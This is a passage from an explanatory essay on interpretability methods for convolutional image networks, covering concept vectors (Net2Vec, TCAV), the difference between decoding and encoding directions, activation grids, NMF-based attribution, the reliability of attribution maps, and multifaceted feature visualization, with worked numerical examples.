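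The pattern held in VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and it was stronger in five versions of AlexNet that had learned without human labels, from signals such as sound or camera motion. Combining channels raised scores five- to sixfold in those networks and two- to fourfold in the supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts across more channels. They may be right, but the ratio also grows when the single-channel score is low, and that score might be low because the network represents the concept poorly overall.

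### Channels shared between concepts

A channel can also be the best one for several concepts. About 15% of the channels in conv1 were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification. An even spread would have given each channel about 11 concepts in segmentation and 19 in classification. Many channels in the deeper layers weren't the best for any concept.

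However, being the best channel for a concept may mean very little in an early layer. Fong and Vedaldi list the channels that are best for the most concepts, along with those concepts. One of them, channel 37 of conv1, is best for 30, including leaves, fields, grass, vineyards and the colour green. Its IoU is 0.19 for leaves, 0.06 for fields, and zero to four decimal places for lockers and cockpits. It looks like a green detector that ranked first for some concepts only because every other channel also scored about zero.

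The better evidence comes from conv5, where 13 channels had an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept, on both the training and the held-out images. Channel 66 scored 0.21 for horses, 0.21 for sheep and 0.20 for cows, and seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal. Channel 248 responded to bicycles, steering wheels and labyrinths, apparently because they all contain circular or swirling patterns. Each channel may detect a single feature that several named concepts share, rather than being polysemantic. If so, "horse" takes several channels partly because the network's features don't match Broden's animal categories.

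A channel's performance alone still helps predict its weight in the combination. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi correlated the channels' individual IoU scores with their weights, after setting negative weights to zero. The correlation was statistically significant for 47% of the concepts in conv1 and 82% in conv5. They conclude that the single-channel and combined views are compatible, and suggest measuring a channel's contribution to a concept by its share of the total absolute weight, |w_k|/‖w‖₁. But with 256 channels, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough for significance at the level they used, so many channels could have weights quite unlike their individual scores.

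### What concept vectors allow

The fitted weights for a concept form a concept vector with one number per channel. Fong and Vedaldi compared concepts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In conv5, the segmentation vector for "dog" was closest to "cat" (0.81), then to "horse" and "muzzle" (both 0.73). The classification vector for "dog" was closest to "muzzle" (0.73), "paw" (0.65) and "tail" (0.52), with no other animal in the top five.

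The difference probably comes from the training images. In segmentation, the dog vector can use features that all furry animals share, because pictures of cats without dogs are not negative examples as they are in classification. A classification label also covers the whole image, so anything that regularly appears with the concept can end up in its vector. The classification vectors for "bird" and "airplane" were close together on Fong and Vedaldi's two-dimensional map, apparently because both often appear against the sky.

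Adding and subtracting vectors also gave sensible results. The vector for "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", and "tree" minus "wood" was closest to "plant" and "flower". But the matches are weak. The cosine with "sky" was 0.17, while two random directions among 256 channels typically have a cosine of about ±0.06. "Sky" did stand out from the runners-up, "patio" and "greenhouse", which had cosines of 0.10. These few hand-picked examples are encouraging, but they don't establish that the network itself combines concepts by adding them.

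Net2Vec learns one vector per concept from all of that concept's training images. Later work fits a separate vector to each image to see how much the instances differ.

### Vectors for whole images

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) also fits a vector to labelled examples, but then measures how the vector relates to the network's answers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images through the network. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations in one layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images' activations. Users can choose concepts outside Broden's vocabulary. In one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

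Kim and colleagues flatten the whole layer into one list, so a TCAV vector has a weight for every neuron, while a Net2Vec vector has one for every channel. In mixed4d, a TCAV vector has 103,488 weights, and a Net2Vec vector would have 528. Because TCAV can give the same channel a different weight at each position, its reading may depend on where in the picture the stripes are. With so many weights and a few dozen images, a great many different directions would separate the two sets perfectly, and the fitting procedure and the random images determine which one TCAV finds.

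The next step uses the network's output. Let h be the score that the later layers compute for a class, such as zebra. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for image x, is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the flattened layer and ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each of its entries. A positive value means that a small step along v would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If 80 out of 100 images have a positive value, the score is 0.8, whether the effects are large or tiny.

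Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer, this test rejected "dotted", which had appeared important for zebras. Related concepts such as stripes and dots can have overlapping vectors, so Kim and colleagues often fit one concept against the others instead of against random images.

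The TCAV paper also tested the method on a case where the right answer was roughly known. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed in the picture. The captions matched the class more reliably in some training sets than in others. If a network still classified pictures well without the captions, it must have learned to use the image. TCAV scores agreed with this test. The image concept scored high for cabs in all four networks, and its score for cucumbers rose as the captions became less reliable. By contrast, 50 crowd workers who looked at saliency maps, which mark the important pixels in one picture at a time, picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

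TCAV can give a result for a whole class, and it tests a concept's effect on the output, which Net2Vec's scores don't. But the derivative measures how the output changes when the activations move along v, and a vector that separates striped images from the rest may not be the direction in which stripes move the activations.

### Reading a concept is different from writing it

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain research, where people had been taking large classifier weights as evidence that a brain region was involved in a task. In the paper's simplest example, one measurement is x₁ = s + d, the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other is x₂ = d, the disturbance alone. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the best weights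 are (1, −1). The weight on x₂ is as large as the weight on x₁, although x₂ contains no signal.

Another of their examples, restated for a layer with two channels, shows the effect of correlated noise. Suppose that, after subtracting each channel's overall average, the channels average (1.5, 0) at positions with a dog and (−1.5, 0) at positions without one. A dog then shifts the average activations along the direction (1, 0), leaving channel 2's average unchanged. But lighting, background and other objects also affect both channels. Let this noise have variance 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with covariance −0.30, so that channel 2 tends to go down when something unrelated to dogs pushes channel 1 up.

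With channel 1 alone, the gap between the two averages is 3 and the standard deviation of the noise is √1.02, about 1.01. The gap is therefore about 3.0 standard deviations wide. For the direction (1, 2), the gap is still 3, because channel 2 adds nothing to it. The variance, however, is

1.02 + 2² · 0.15 + 2 · 2 · (−0.30) = 0.42

which makes the standard deviation about 0.65 and the gap 4.6 standard deviations. Channel 2 helps because it cancels some of channel 1's noise. No direction separates the two groups better than (1, 2), so a good classifier will find it.

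That direction is excellent for detecting dogs, but it is 63 degrees away from the one along which dogs change the activations. Two thirds of its total weight falls on a channel that doesn't respond to dogs, so measuring contributions by |w_k|/‖w‖₁ would rank the wrong channel as more important. The number of channels Net2Vec needs to read out a concept may be inflated in the same way, since some may only cancel noise. Two concepts may also have similar vectors because they share the same background.

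The original direction can be recovered by computing how each channel varies together with the reading. In the example, the noise has these covariances with the reading along (1, 2):

channel 1: 1.02 + 2 · (−0.30) = 0.42
channel 2: −0.30 + 2 · 0.15 = 0

Dividing by the reading's variance, 0.42, gives (1, 0). An even simpler method, with labelled examples, is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

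The same seems to be true inside convolutional networks. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue that a filter's weights depend largely on what the filter has to cancel. They examined every neuron in VGG16 and found that a direction estimated from the data captured more of the information in the neuron's input than its weight vector did.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured what this does to concept vectors. They made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, for example by printing a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was, although the classifier's vector was better at telling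 the images apart. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of averages because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept, but that is a reasonable way to define how the network represents a concept.

The choice of vector can change TCAV's result. Pahde and colleagues used a two-dimensional example in which the class score has weights (1, −1) and the concept moves activations along (1, 1). The score doesn't depend on the concept, since 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0. Using the difference of averages as the vector correctly gave a sensitivity of zero. With the classifier's vector, the sensitivity could be positive or negative, depending on the direction of the noise.

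They also tried to reduce a network's reliance on the timestamp by training the network further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's vector. This tests the vector more directly, because the penalty should have little effect if the vector misses what the network uses. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the total attribution fell from 62% to 26% when the vector was the difference of averages, but only to 54–60% with vectors from four kinds of classifier. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, neither kind of vector changed the share much.

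The difference of averages removes noise that is unrelated to the concept, but it can't remove something that regularly appears with the concept. If all the dog pictures have grass in them and the others don't, the difference includes grass. When the goal is only to detect a concept, Pahde and colleagues recommend using the classifier's vector instead.

### Fitting both directions at once

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, by Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), treats each concept as a pair of directions. The decoding direction w serves to read the concept from an activation vector and so to find where it appears in the image. The encoding direction s is the one along which the concept changes the activation vector, so moving along it shows how the output responds to more or less of the concept. The underlying model of the activation vector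 at position p is

x_p = Σ_i α_(p,i) · s_i + Σ_f β_(p,f) · d_f + c

where α_(p,i) is the amount of concept i, the d_f are disturbances unrelated to any of the concepts, and c is a constant. For a clean reading, w_i must be at right angles to every disturbance and to the encoding directions of all the other concepts.

Fitting the method requires no concept labels. It groups activation vectors so that each position belongs to only a few groups, and the boundary of each group gives a decoding direction. The encoding direction comes from the covariance between the activations and the reading, as in the example above, but computed only over positions where the concept is present. Many concepts exclude each other. For example, a patch of car is never a patch of tree, so the two are negatively correlated across all positions, and an estimate over all of them would mix some of one concept's direction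 into the other's. Another part of the training objective penalises overlap between a decoding direction and the other concepts' encoding directions.

To tie the pairs to what the network does, Doumanoglou and colleagues also assume that when every detector is exactly on its boundary, the network should give all classes equal probability. During fitting, they shift the activation vectors to that point, run the rest of the network, and favour pairs that make the class probabilities as even as possible. This assumption is plausible but not obviously right, since a network could have a default answer for images without clear content.

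On synthetic data with three concepts and two disturbances, the method recovered the true encoding directions almost exactly. This mainly confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the data were generated under those assumptions. The true directions in real networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues devised a consistency check. They started from images containing a concept, changed the pixels to raise the decoding direction's reading, and recorded which way the activation vectors moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine above 0.7 with that movement, meaning an angle of less than about 45 degrees. A random direction in a layer of several hundred channels would be nearly at right angles to it. However, the check relies on artificially exaggerated images, and ordinary changes in a concept might move the activations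 differently.

The decoding directions matched human concepts better than the channels did. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, 512 directions covered 264 to 269 distinct Broden concepts, depending on the method variant, compared with 204 for the layer's 512 channels and 63 for principal components. At least one detector was active at 86% of positions with the directions, compared with 49% with the channels.

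The encoding directions affected the network's answers slightly less, on average, than the channels did. Average influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 to 0.63 for the encoding directions, 0.69 for channels and 0.74 for principal components, which were the least interpretable of the three. Choosing directions that match human concepts well therefore doesn't reliably find the ones with the largest effect. A high average doesn't show that a direction is a natural unit for the network, though, because a direction that mixes many features may well disturb many classes at once.

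## Reading the activations of one image

Net2Vec and TCAV need someone to choose a concept and collect pictures of it before they can look for its direction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead starts with one photograph, without a chosen concept. Its methods visualize the block of activations that the photograph produces in a layer, here InceptionV1's mixed4d.

### From a vector to a picture

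The semantic dictionary, the simplest of these displays, sorts the channels at one position by activation and shows a synthesised picture of what each of the strongest responds to. Lucid, the open-source library that accompanies the article, shows the top four. For a photograph of a Labrador, the pictures include some that resemble floppy ears, snouts and fur. Pictures keep details that a one-word label would lose. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them.

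Four channels out of 528 leave out a lot, and the display is only as good as the meanings of the individual channels. An activation grid shows the whole vector at each position instead:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the activation vector at each of the 196 positions.
2. For each vector v, synthesise an image whose own activation vector h points in nearly the same direction as v.
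3. Arrange the 196 new images in a 14×14 grid, each at the position its vector came from.
4. Scale the area of each tile by the length of v, so that positions with stronger activations take up more space.

The second step is feature visualization with a mixture of channels as the target. The dot product h·v, the obvious quantity to maximise, depends on the length of h as well as its alignment with v. Suppose v = (3, 4). An image that reproduces v exactly has h = (3, 4) and scores 3·3 + 4·4 = 25. An image that activates only the first channel, with h = (10, 0), scores 30. Maximising the dot product would therefore favour the second image, although it doesn't activate the second channel, which is the larger component of v.

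*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) therefore multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

(h · v) · cos(h, v)^n = (h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)^n

The cosine is 1 for the exact match and 30/(10 · 5) = 0.6 for (10, 0). With n = 1, the scores become 25 and 18, so the exact match scores higher. A larger n makes the objective stricter about angle. A vector at this angle to v, about 53 degrees, must be 1.7 times as long as the exact match to tie with it under the plain dot product, 2.8 times with n = 1, and almost 13 times with n = 4.

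The code in Lucid's *Activation Grids* doesn't set a cosine power, so two grids of the same photograph can differ just because they use different objectives. The atlas researchers also got better pictures by whitening the activations, which evens out how much they vary in different directions, though they didn't fully understand why this helped.

A tile is also only one of many images that could produce roughly the same direction. Lucid's first version optimises every tile separately, so a snout facing left can end up next to one facing right. The improved version sorts the vectors into six groups and builds each tile partly from its own pixels and partly from images shared within the groups. Each tile can still become any image, but the shared part makes similar solutions easier to find. This makes the grid easier to look at, but some of the resemblance between its tiles comes from how Lucid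 draws them.

The tiles can't show much context either. Lucid's example renders them 48 pixels wide, while the receptive field at mixed4d is 363 pixels wide. If grass at the edge of the photograph changed the vector over the dog's ear, the tile has to produce that change some other way, such as by adding a grassy texture to the ear.

### Which positions and channels support a class

A large tile in the grid means strong activations, but these may have little effect on the network's answer. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues computed how much each hidden neuron in ResNet-50 contributed to the output. The contributions were concentrated in fewer places in the image than the activations were. Some strongly active neurons lowered the score of the class the network chose.

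*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates a neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

contribution[x, y, z] = a[x, y, z] · ∂s/∂a[x, y, z]

Here s is the score for a class before the network converts its scores to probabilities. If a neuron has the value 3 and s rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in that value, the neuron's contribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The calculation treats the rest of the network as linear, so it predicts that setting the neuron to 0 would lower s by 1.5.

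InceptionV1 has layers that pass on only the largest value in each small window, which makes the gradients noisy and gives them checkerboard patterns. To correct this in its maps of positions, the article spreads the gradient over all the values in a window, in proportion to their size, and cancels the checkerboard patterns.

Adding up the contributions of all the channels at one position gives the position's attribution, and adding up one channel's contributions over all the positions gives the channel's attribution. Both sums can hide a lot. Suppose two positions and two channels make these contributions to the Labrador score:

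| | Ear channel | Whisker channel | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Position 2 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Channel total | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The position totals hide the fact that the two places, which look equally and mildly helpful, help for opposite reasons. The whisker channel looks irrelevant in the channel totals because its 3-point effects at the two positions cancel out.

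Real networks have this kind of cancellation. Melander and colleagues added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the sizes of the two were highly correlated, so channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. The correlation weakened with depth. A channel's total is therefore more likely to be misleading in an early layer than in a late one.

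As the article acknowledges, a high position total over the Labrador's ear also doesn't show whether the ear, the fur or the grass behind it supported the class. The activation grid doesn't separate them either, because its tile for that position combines all three in one picture. Separate contributions for every channel would help, but there are too many to look through at every position.

### Sorting one photograph into groups

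To get a number of parts that a person can handle, the article looks for neurons that tend to be active together. It writes the block of activations as a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel, 196 by 528 for mixed4d. It then uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to approximate this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ S · G, with no negative entries in S or G

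With six groups, G has six rows of 528 weights, and each row is a direction in the layer. Each of S's six columns has 196 numbers, which give the amount of one group at each position. A group is thus a weighted list of channels and a map of where they were active. The algorithm chooses both matrices to minimise the squared difference between A and S · G. The six groups take up 6 · (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, compared with 103,488 in the original block.

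Suppose a layer has three channels and a photograph has three positions, with these activation vectors:

position 1: (2, 1, 0)
position 2: (4, 2, 0)
position 3: (0, 1, 3)

The second vector is twice the first, so two groups are enough. With the groups (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), the amounts are (1, 0) at position 1, (2, 0) at position 2 and (0, 1) at position 3. Multiplying these amounts by the groups gives the original matrix exactly. Channel 2 belongs to both groups, which a display of separate channels couldn't show.

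Allowing negative entries would usually give a closer fit with the same number of groups. The article excludes them because the groups seemed more independent and meaningful without them. This is a judgement by eye, but it is plausible, because groups that can only add to one another can't cancel one another's errors.

Lucid applies the method to a photograph of a dog and a cat. It synthesises a picture for each group's direction. To compute a group's attribution to a class, it multiplies the group's share of every activation by the matching gradient and sums the products. The table lists the six groups from left to right by where each is strongest in the photograph.

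| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 strongly support "Labrador retriever", and group 6 counts against it while mildly supporting "tiger cat". These attributions are more informative than a map of positions alone, because each belongs to a set of channels as well as a region. But the part of the activations that the six groups fail to reconstruct gets no attribution, and even if that part is small, it could have a large effect on the score.

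The user also chooses the number of groups. Lucid uses six for the dog and cat and five for a photograph of flowers. Too few groups may combine an ear with the fur around it, and too many may split the ear across several groups.

The user also has to choose what to factorise. Factorising the activations, as Lucid does here, gives groups that describe what the layer detected. The article suggests factorising the gradients to find what would change the answer, or the attributions to find what produced it. A set of channels can be prominent in one of these and almost absent from another, so the groups depend on this choice as well as on the photograph. The article also describes a way to make the groups in one layer combine naturally into those of the next, though the researchers weren't confident that it was the best way.

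### Why the groups do not transfer

The article says the groups are specific to one photograph: "each image requires calculating a unique set of groups." It doesn't measure how badly they would fit another image, but the three-channel example shows what can go wrong.

Suppose a second photograph produces the vector (2, 0, 3). The closest mixture of the old groups is about 0.63 · (2, 1, 0) + 0.84 · (0, 1, 3), or roughly (1.27, 1.47, 2.51). The squared length of the new vector is 2² + 3² = 13, and the squared error is about 2.94, so about 23% of the squared length remains unexplained. The mixture also puts 1.47 in channel 2, which is 0 in the new vector, because both old groups contain channel 2 and no positive mixture of them can leave it out. Allowing negative amounts wouldn't reduce the error, because the mixture with the smallest error has positive amounts even when negative ones are allowed.

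Groups can also fail because two features always appear together. Suppose the first photograph had contained the two groups only in equal amounts, perhaps because every patch with a floppy ear also had brown fur. Every vector would then be a multiple of (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). One group would rebuild the photograph perfectly, so we couldn't detect the problem from that photograph alone. In a photograph with only the first feature, the vector would be (2, 1, 0), and the best multiple of (2, 2, 3) would leave 58% of its squared length unexplained.

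In most layers, a single photograph also has too few positions for its activation vectors to span every dimension. A set of vectors can't span more dimensions than it has vectors, so in mixed4d the 196 vectors from one photograph span at most 196 of the 528 dimensions. At least 332 independent directions are therefore at right angles to all of them and give a reading of zero everywhere in the photograph.

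Adding one of those unseen directions to any candidate direction for floppy ears produces a new direction that gives exactly the same reading at all 196 positions. The two directions may give completely different readings on the next photograph, and we cannot tell from the first one which of them is right.

The bound is also loose, because neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields and many of their vectors are nearly the same. Six groups describe at most six dimensions. A channel that is inactive everywhere in the photograph gets a weight of zero in every group. If a channel responds to both dogs and cars, a photograph without cars won't show its response to cars.

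The shortage gets worse with depth, because the grid shrinks while the number of channels grows. A late layer with a 7×7 grid and 1,024 channels has only 49 positions, so one image leaves at least 975 dimensions unseen. An earlier layer with 28×28 positions and 256 channels has more positions than channels, so the rank argument no longer applies. But a photograph of a dog on a lawn still contains mostly dog and lawn, so its activations may not show many of the layer's other features.

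A researcher could try fitting the old groups to another photograph of a Labrador on grass, and the fit might well be close. *Less is More* (2024) also uses NMF to find a small set of features for each image, but then relates the features across images of the same class. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) factorises many images together. *CRAFT* (2022) keeps the directions from such a factorisation fixed and computes only their amounts in a new image.

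### How far to trust an attribution from one image

The article discusses whether its own displays can be trusted and raises two concerns. One is whether a neuron has a reasonably consistent meaning across images, and whether its synthesised picture shows that meaning. The researchers acknowledge that polysemantic channels have no consistent meaning, but they argue that a detector can be useful without being perfect. That is reasonable, but someone looking at a single photograph can't tell whether the detector has failed on it.

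Attribution based on gradients can also mislead, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the Labrador score rises by 1 point per unit of the ear channel's activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stops rising. If the activation is 3, the gradient is zero, so the contribution calculated from it is also zero, although switching the channel off would lower the score by 2 points.

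Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 2/3 and the contribution is 3 · 2/3 = 2. The method is complete, meaning the contributions add up to the change in the score. Melander and colleagues used it for most of their analysis, partly because activation times gradient tends to be noisy when computed at a single point.

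When features interact, more than one way of dividing the credit can satisfy completeness. Suppose the score is the product of an ear channel and a fur channel, both at 1. If both start at 0 and the ear channel is raised first, the score doesn't change until the fur channel is raised, so fur gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the ear channel gets it. The article calls this path dependence. Integrated Gradients raises both channels together and gives each half a point, while activation times gradient gives each a full point, for a total of 2 when the score is 1. The researchers expected path dependence to be a minor problem between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. In their experience, attribution to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to pixels.

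Later experiments partly support them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, joined four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and measured what fraction of the positive attribution for one class fell in the quarter showing that class. An attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 attributions per method.

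Multiplying the input by the gradient did poorly at the pixels, where positive attribution fell outside the correct quarter almost as often as inside it. The same formula improved steadily at deeper layers. At the last convolutional layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM, a popular method usually applied only there. The trend held in seven networks, including InceptionV1. Attributions at mixed4d are therefore probably better than pixel maps but worse than those from the end of the network.

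An attribution method can score low on this test without being wrong. If two quarters contain different breeds of dog, the network may use fur in one as evidence for the breed in the other. Rao and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each quarter had its own classifier, unconnected to the other three, so any attribution outside the correct quarter had to be an error. They also put the same class in two opposite quarters.

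Grad-CAM highlighted both copies, although only one could affect the score. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying it by the activations, so a channel gets the same weight everywhere. Activation times gradient keeps a separate gradient for each position. Those gradients were zero in the disconnected quarters, and the method made almost no errors. This supports the article's formula over Grad-CAM's for finding where the evidence is, but the test doesn't check whether the formula credits the right channels there.

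Rao and colleagues also sorted the maps from best to worst instead of picking examples. The methods behaved consistently on most images, but all of them did badly on some. A convincing map for one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

An attribution can also highlight the correct region and still reveal little about what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of classification performance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no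 longer predicted the animal.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance per pixel, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training or equally common on cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, also highlighted the watermark.

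A map that highlights the watermark in one photograph hardly helps to tell the three groups of networks apart. Someone who concluded from it that the network had learned a shortcut would be right only for the first group.

Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may still be real. A network that treats the watermark as noise has to compensate for it, just as a classifier can put weight on a channel that contains only a disturbance. A network that has never seen a watermark may also react to one. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their results cast more doubt on the inference from "important in this image" to "informative about the class" than on the claim that the output is sensitive to the watermark's pixels.

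These attributions were all for pixels, so the numbers may not carry over to hidden layers. In one test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that bright pixels had small values. The networks classified as well as before, but two methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Methods that multiply by the input depend on which colour is coded as zero. This is probably less of a problem in hidden layers, because zero there means that a detector found nothing, whereas for a pixel it is only a convention.

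A simple check is to compute the attribution for a second class and see whether it changes. *CASE* (2025) reports that popular saliency methods often give nearly identical maps for different classes in the same image, so those maps can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. Lucid's attributions for the dog and cat pass this check, since four of the six groups have opposite signs for the two classes.

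Repeating the attribution on slightly altered copies of the photograph is also worthwhile. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) cites earlier findings that changes too small to see can greatly change an attribution map without changing the network's top answer. Those changes were designed to disrupt the map, so ordinary variation between photographs may affect it less.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5. But two methods with different baselines or paths compute different quantities, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Their disagreement is informative only when the methods use the same baseline and path.

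Agreement between methods wouldn't be enough either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour. A method is linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear. Activation times gradient generally isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it has no guarantee of its own.

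Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the Labrador, a researcher could remove the ear group's share of the activations, rerun the remaining layers, and measure how far the score drops. Repeating this with other photographs would show whether the ear affects the network's score in general or only in the first photograph.

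## What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually describe how a channel or direction behaves across more than one photograph by showing either a picture optimised to activate it or the photographs from a large collection that activate it most. Both displays show only the very top of its activation range, though they seem to summarise a whole dataset.

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs. In a layer with a 14×14 grid, each channel has 196 values per photograph, or 9.8 million across the set. Network Dissection's rule treats a channel as active at its top 0.5% of positions, which would be 49,000 of these. A display of the top fifteen patches shows about one in 3,300 of those 49,000, and none of the weaker responses.

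### Why one run finds one peak

Gradient ascent stops at a peak, where no small change to the image raises the activation, but there may be other peaks. Suppose that images vary along a single line, with cat faces around t = −2 and car fronts around t = 2, and that a channel's activation is

a(t) = max(0, 5 − (t + 2)², 4 − (t − 2)²)

At t = −1 the slope is −2, so the ascent moves left and ends at the cat face, where the activation is 5. At t = 1 the slope is +2, so the ascent moves right and ends at the car front, where the activation is 4. The two curves cross at t = 1/8. Wherever the channel is active, an ascent that starts left of that point ends at the cat and one that starts right of it ends at the car, so a single run cannot find both.

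Repeating the run from different noise usually helps little. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites a 2009 finding that many random starts usually ended in the same picture. One plausible reason is that a network responds to all noise in much the same way. If every noise image in the example lies near t = 0, every run ends at the cat.

A list of top photographs can also hide the channel's response to cars. If the collection contains fifteen cat faces with activations above 4, and cars activate the channel almost as strongly but never above 4, the top fifteen photographs will include no cars.

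Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens between two facets in CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They took two different-looking photographs of the same class, made eight blends between them, and ran gradient ascent on the class output starting from each blend. For ostriches, the runs produced either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain, rather than a mixture.

For the bell pepper class, optimisation produced whole peppers even when it started from an image of a stuffed or cut one. Whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search reaches them from most nearby starting points, or the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with the class. The optimised image looks the same in either case, so it can't show whether the search failed or the network never learned the connection.

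### A separate start for each facet

The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose keeps the gradient ascent and changes where it begins. For a class output, it works as follows.

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record each one's 4,096 activations in fc7, the last hidden layer.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal components, and then to a point on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
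3. Divide the points into ten clusters with k-means, which places ten centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.
4. Average the 15 photographs closest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Run gradient ascent from each of the ten blurry averages.

For the "grocery store" output, this method produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bow tie", it produced ties on a white background, on one or two people, and on cats. A single run from noise might have produced only one of these, or a picture combining fragments of several.

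For a hidden neuron, the method takes the 1,000 validation images (2% of the set) that activate it most and clusters them by their activation vectors in that neuron's layer. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they also differed in the number and kind of objects. The researchers picked the pictured neurons by hand to show variety, so the pictures show how multifaceted a neuron can be but not how multifaceted most neurons are.

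Gradient ascent on an image to activate one neuron in fc6, the first fully connected layer, produced something that looked like a scuba diver merged with a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The clusters may have been too coarse to separate these, or the neuron may respond to anything underwater. Two attribution methods didn't settle which. For some other neurons in the fully connected layers, completely different starting images, such as a white photocopier and a truck, led to the same yellow dog. A good starting image therefore makes the ascent more likely to find a new facet, but doesn't guarantee it.

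The user also sets the number of clusters, so ten clusters give ten pictures whether the neuron has two facets or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the true number. The clusters come from photographs, so a facet missing from the collection won't get its own starting image. Some of what appears in each picture also comes from the starting image, because the ascent redraws the objects but tends to keep the average's colours and general layout.

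*Feature Visualization* gets several pictures without clustering any photographs. It optimises a group of images together and adds a diversity term to the objective, which rewards them for differing from one another. In outline, for n images,

objective = a(x_1) + … + a(x_n) + λ · D(x_1, …, x_n)

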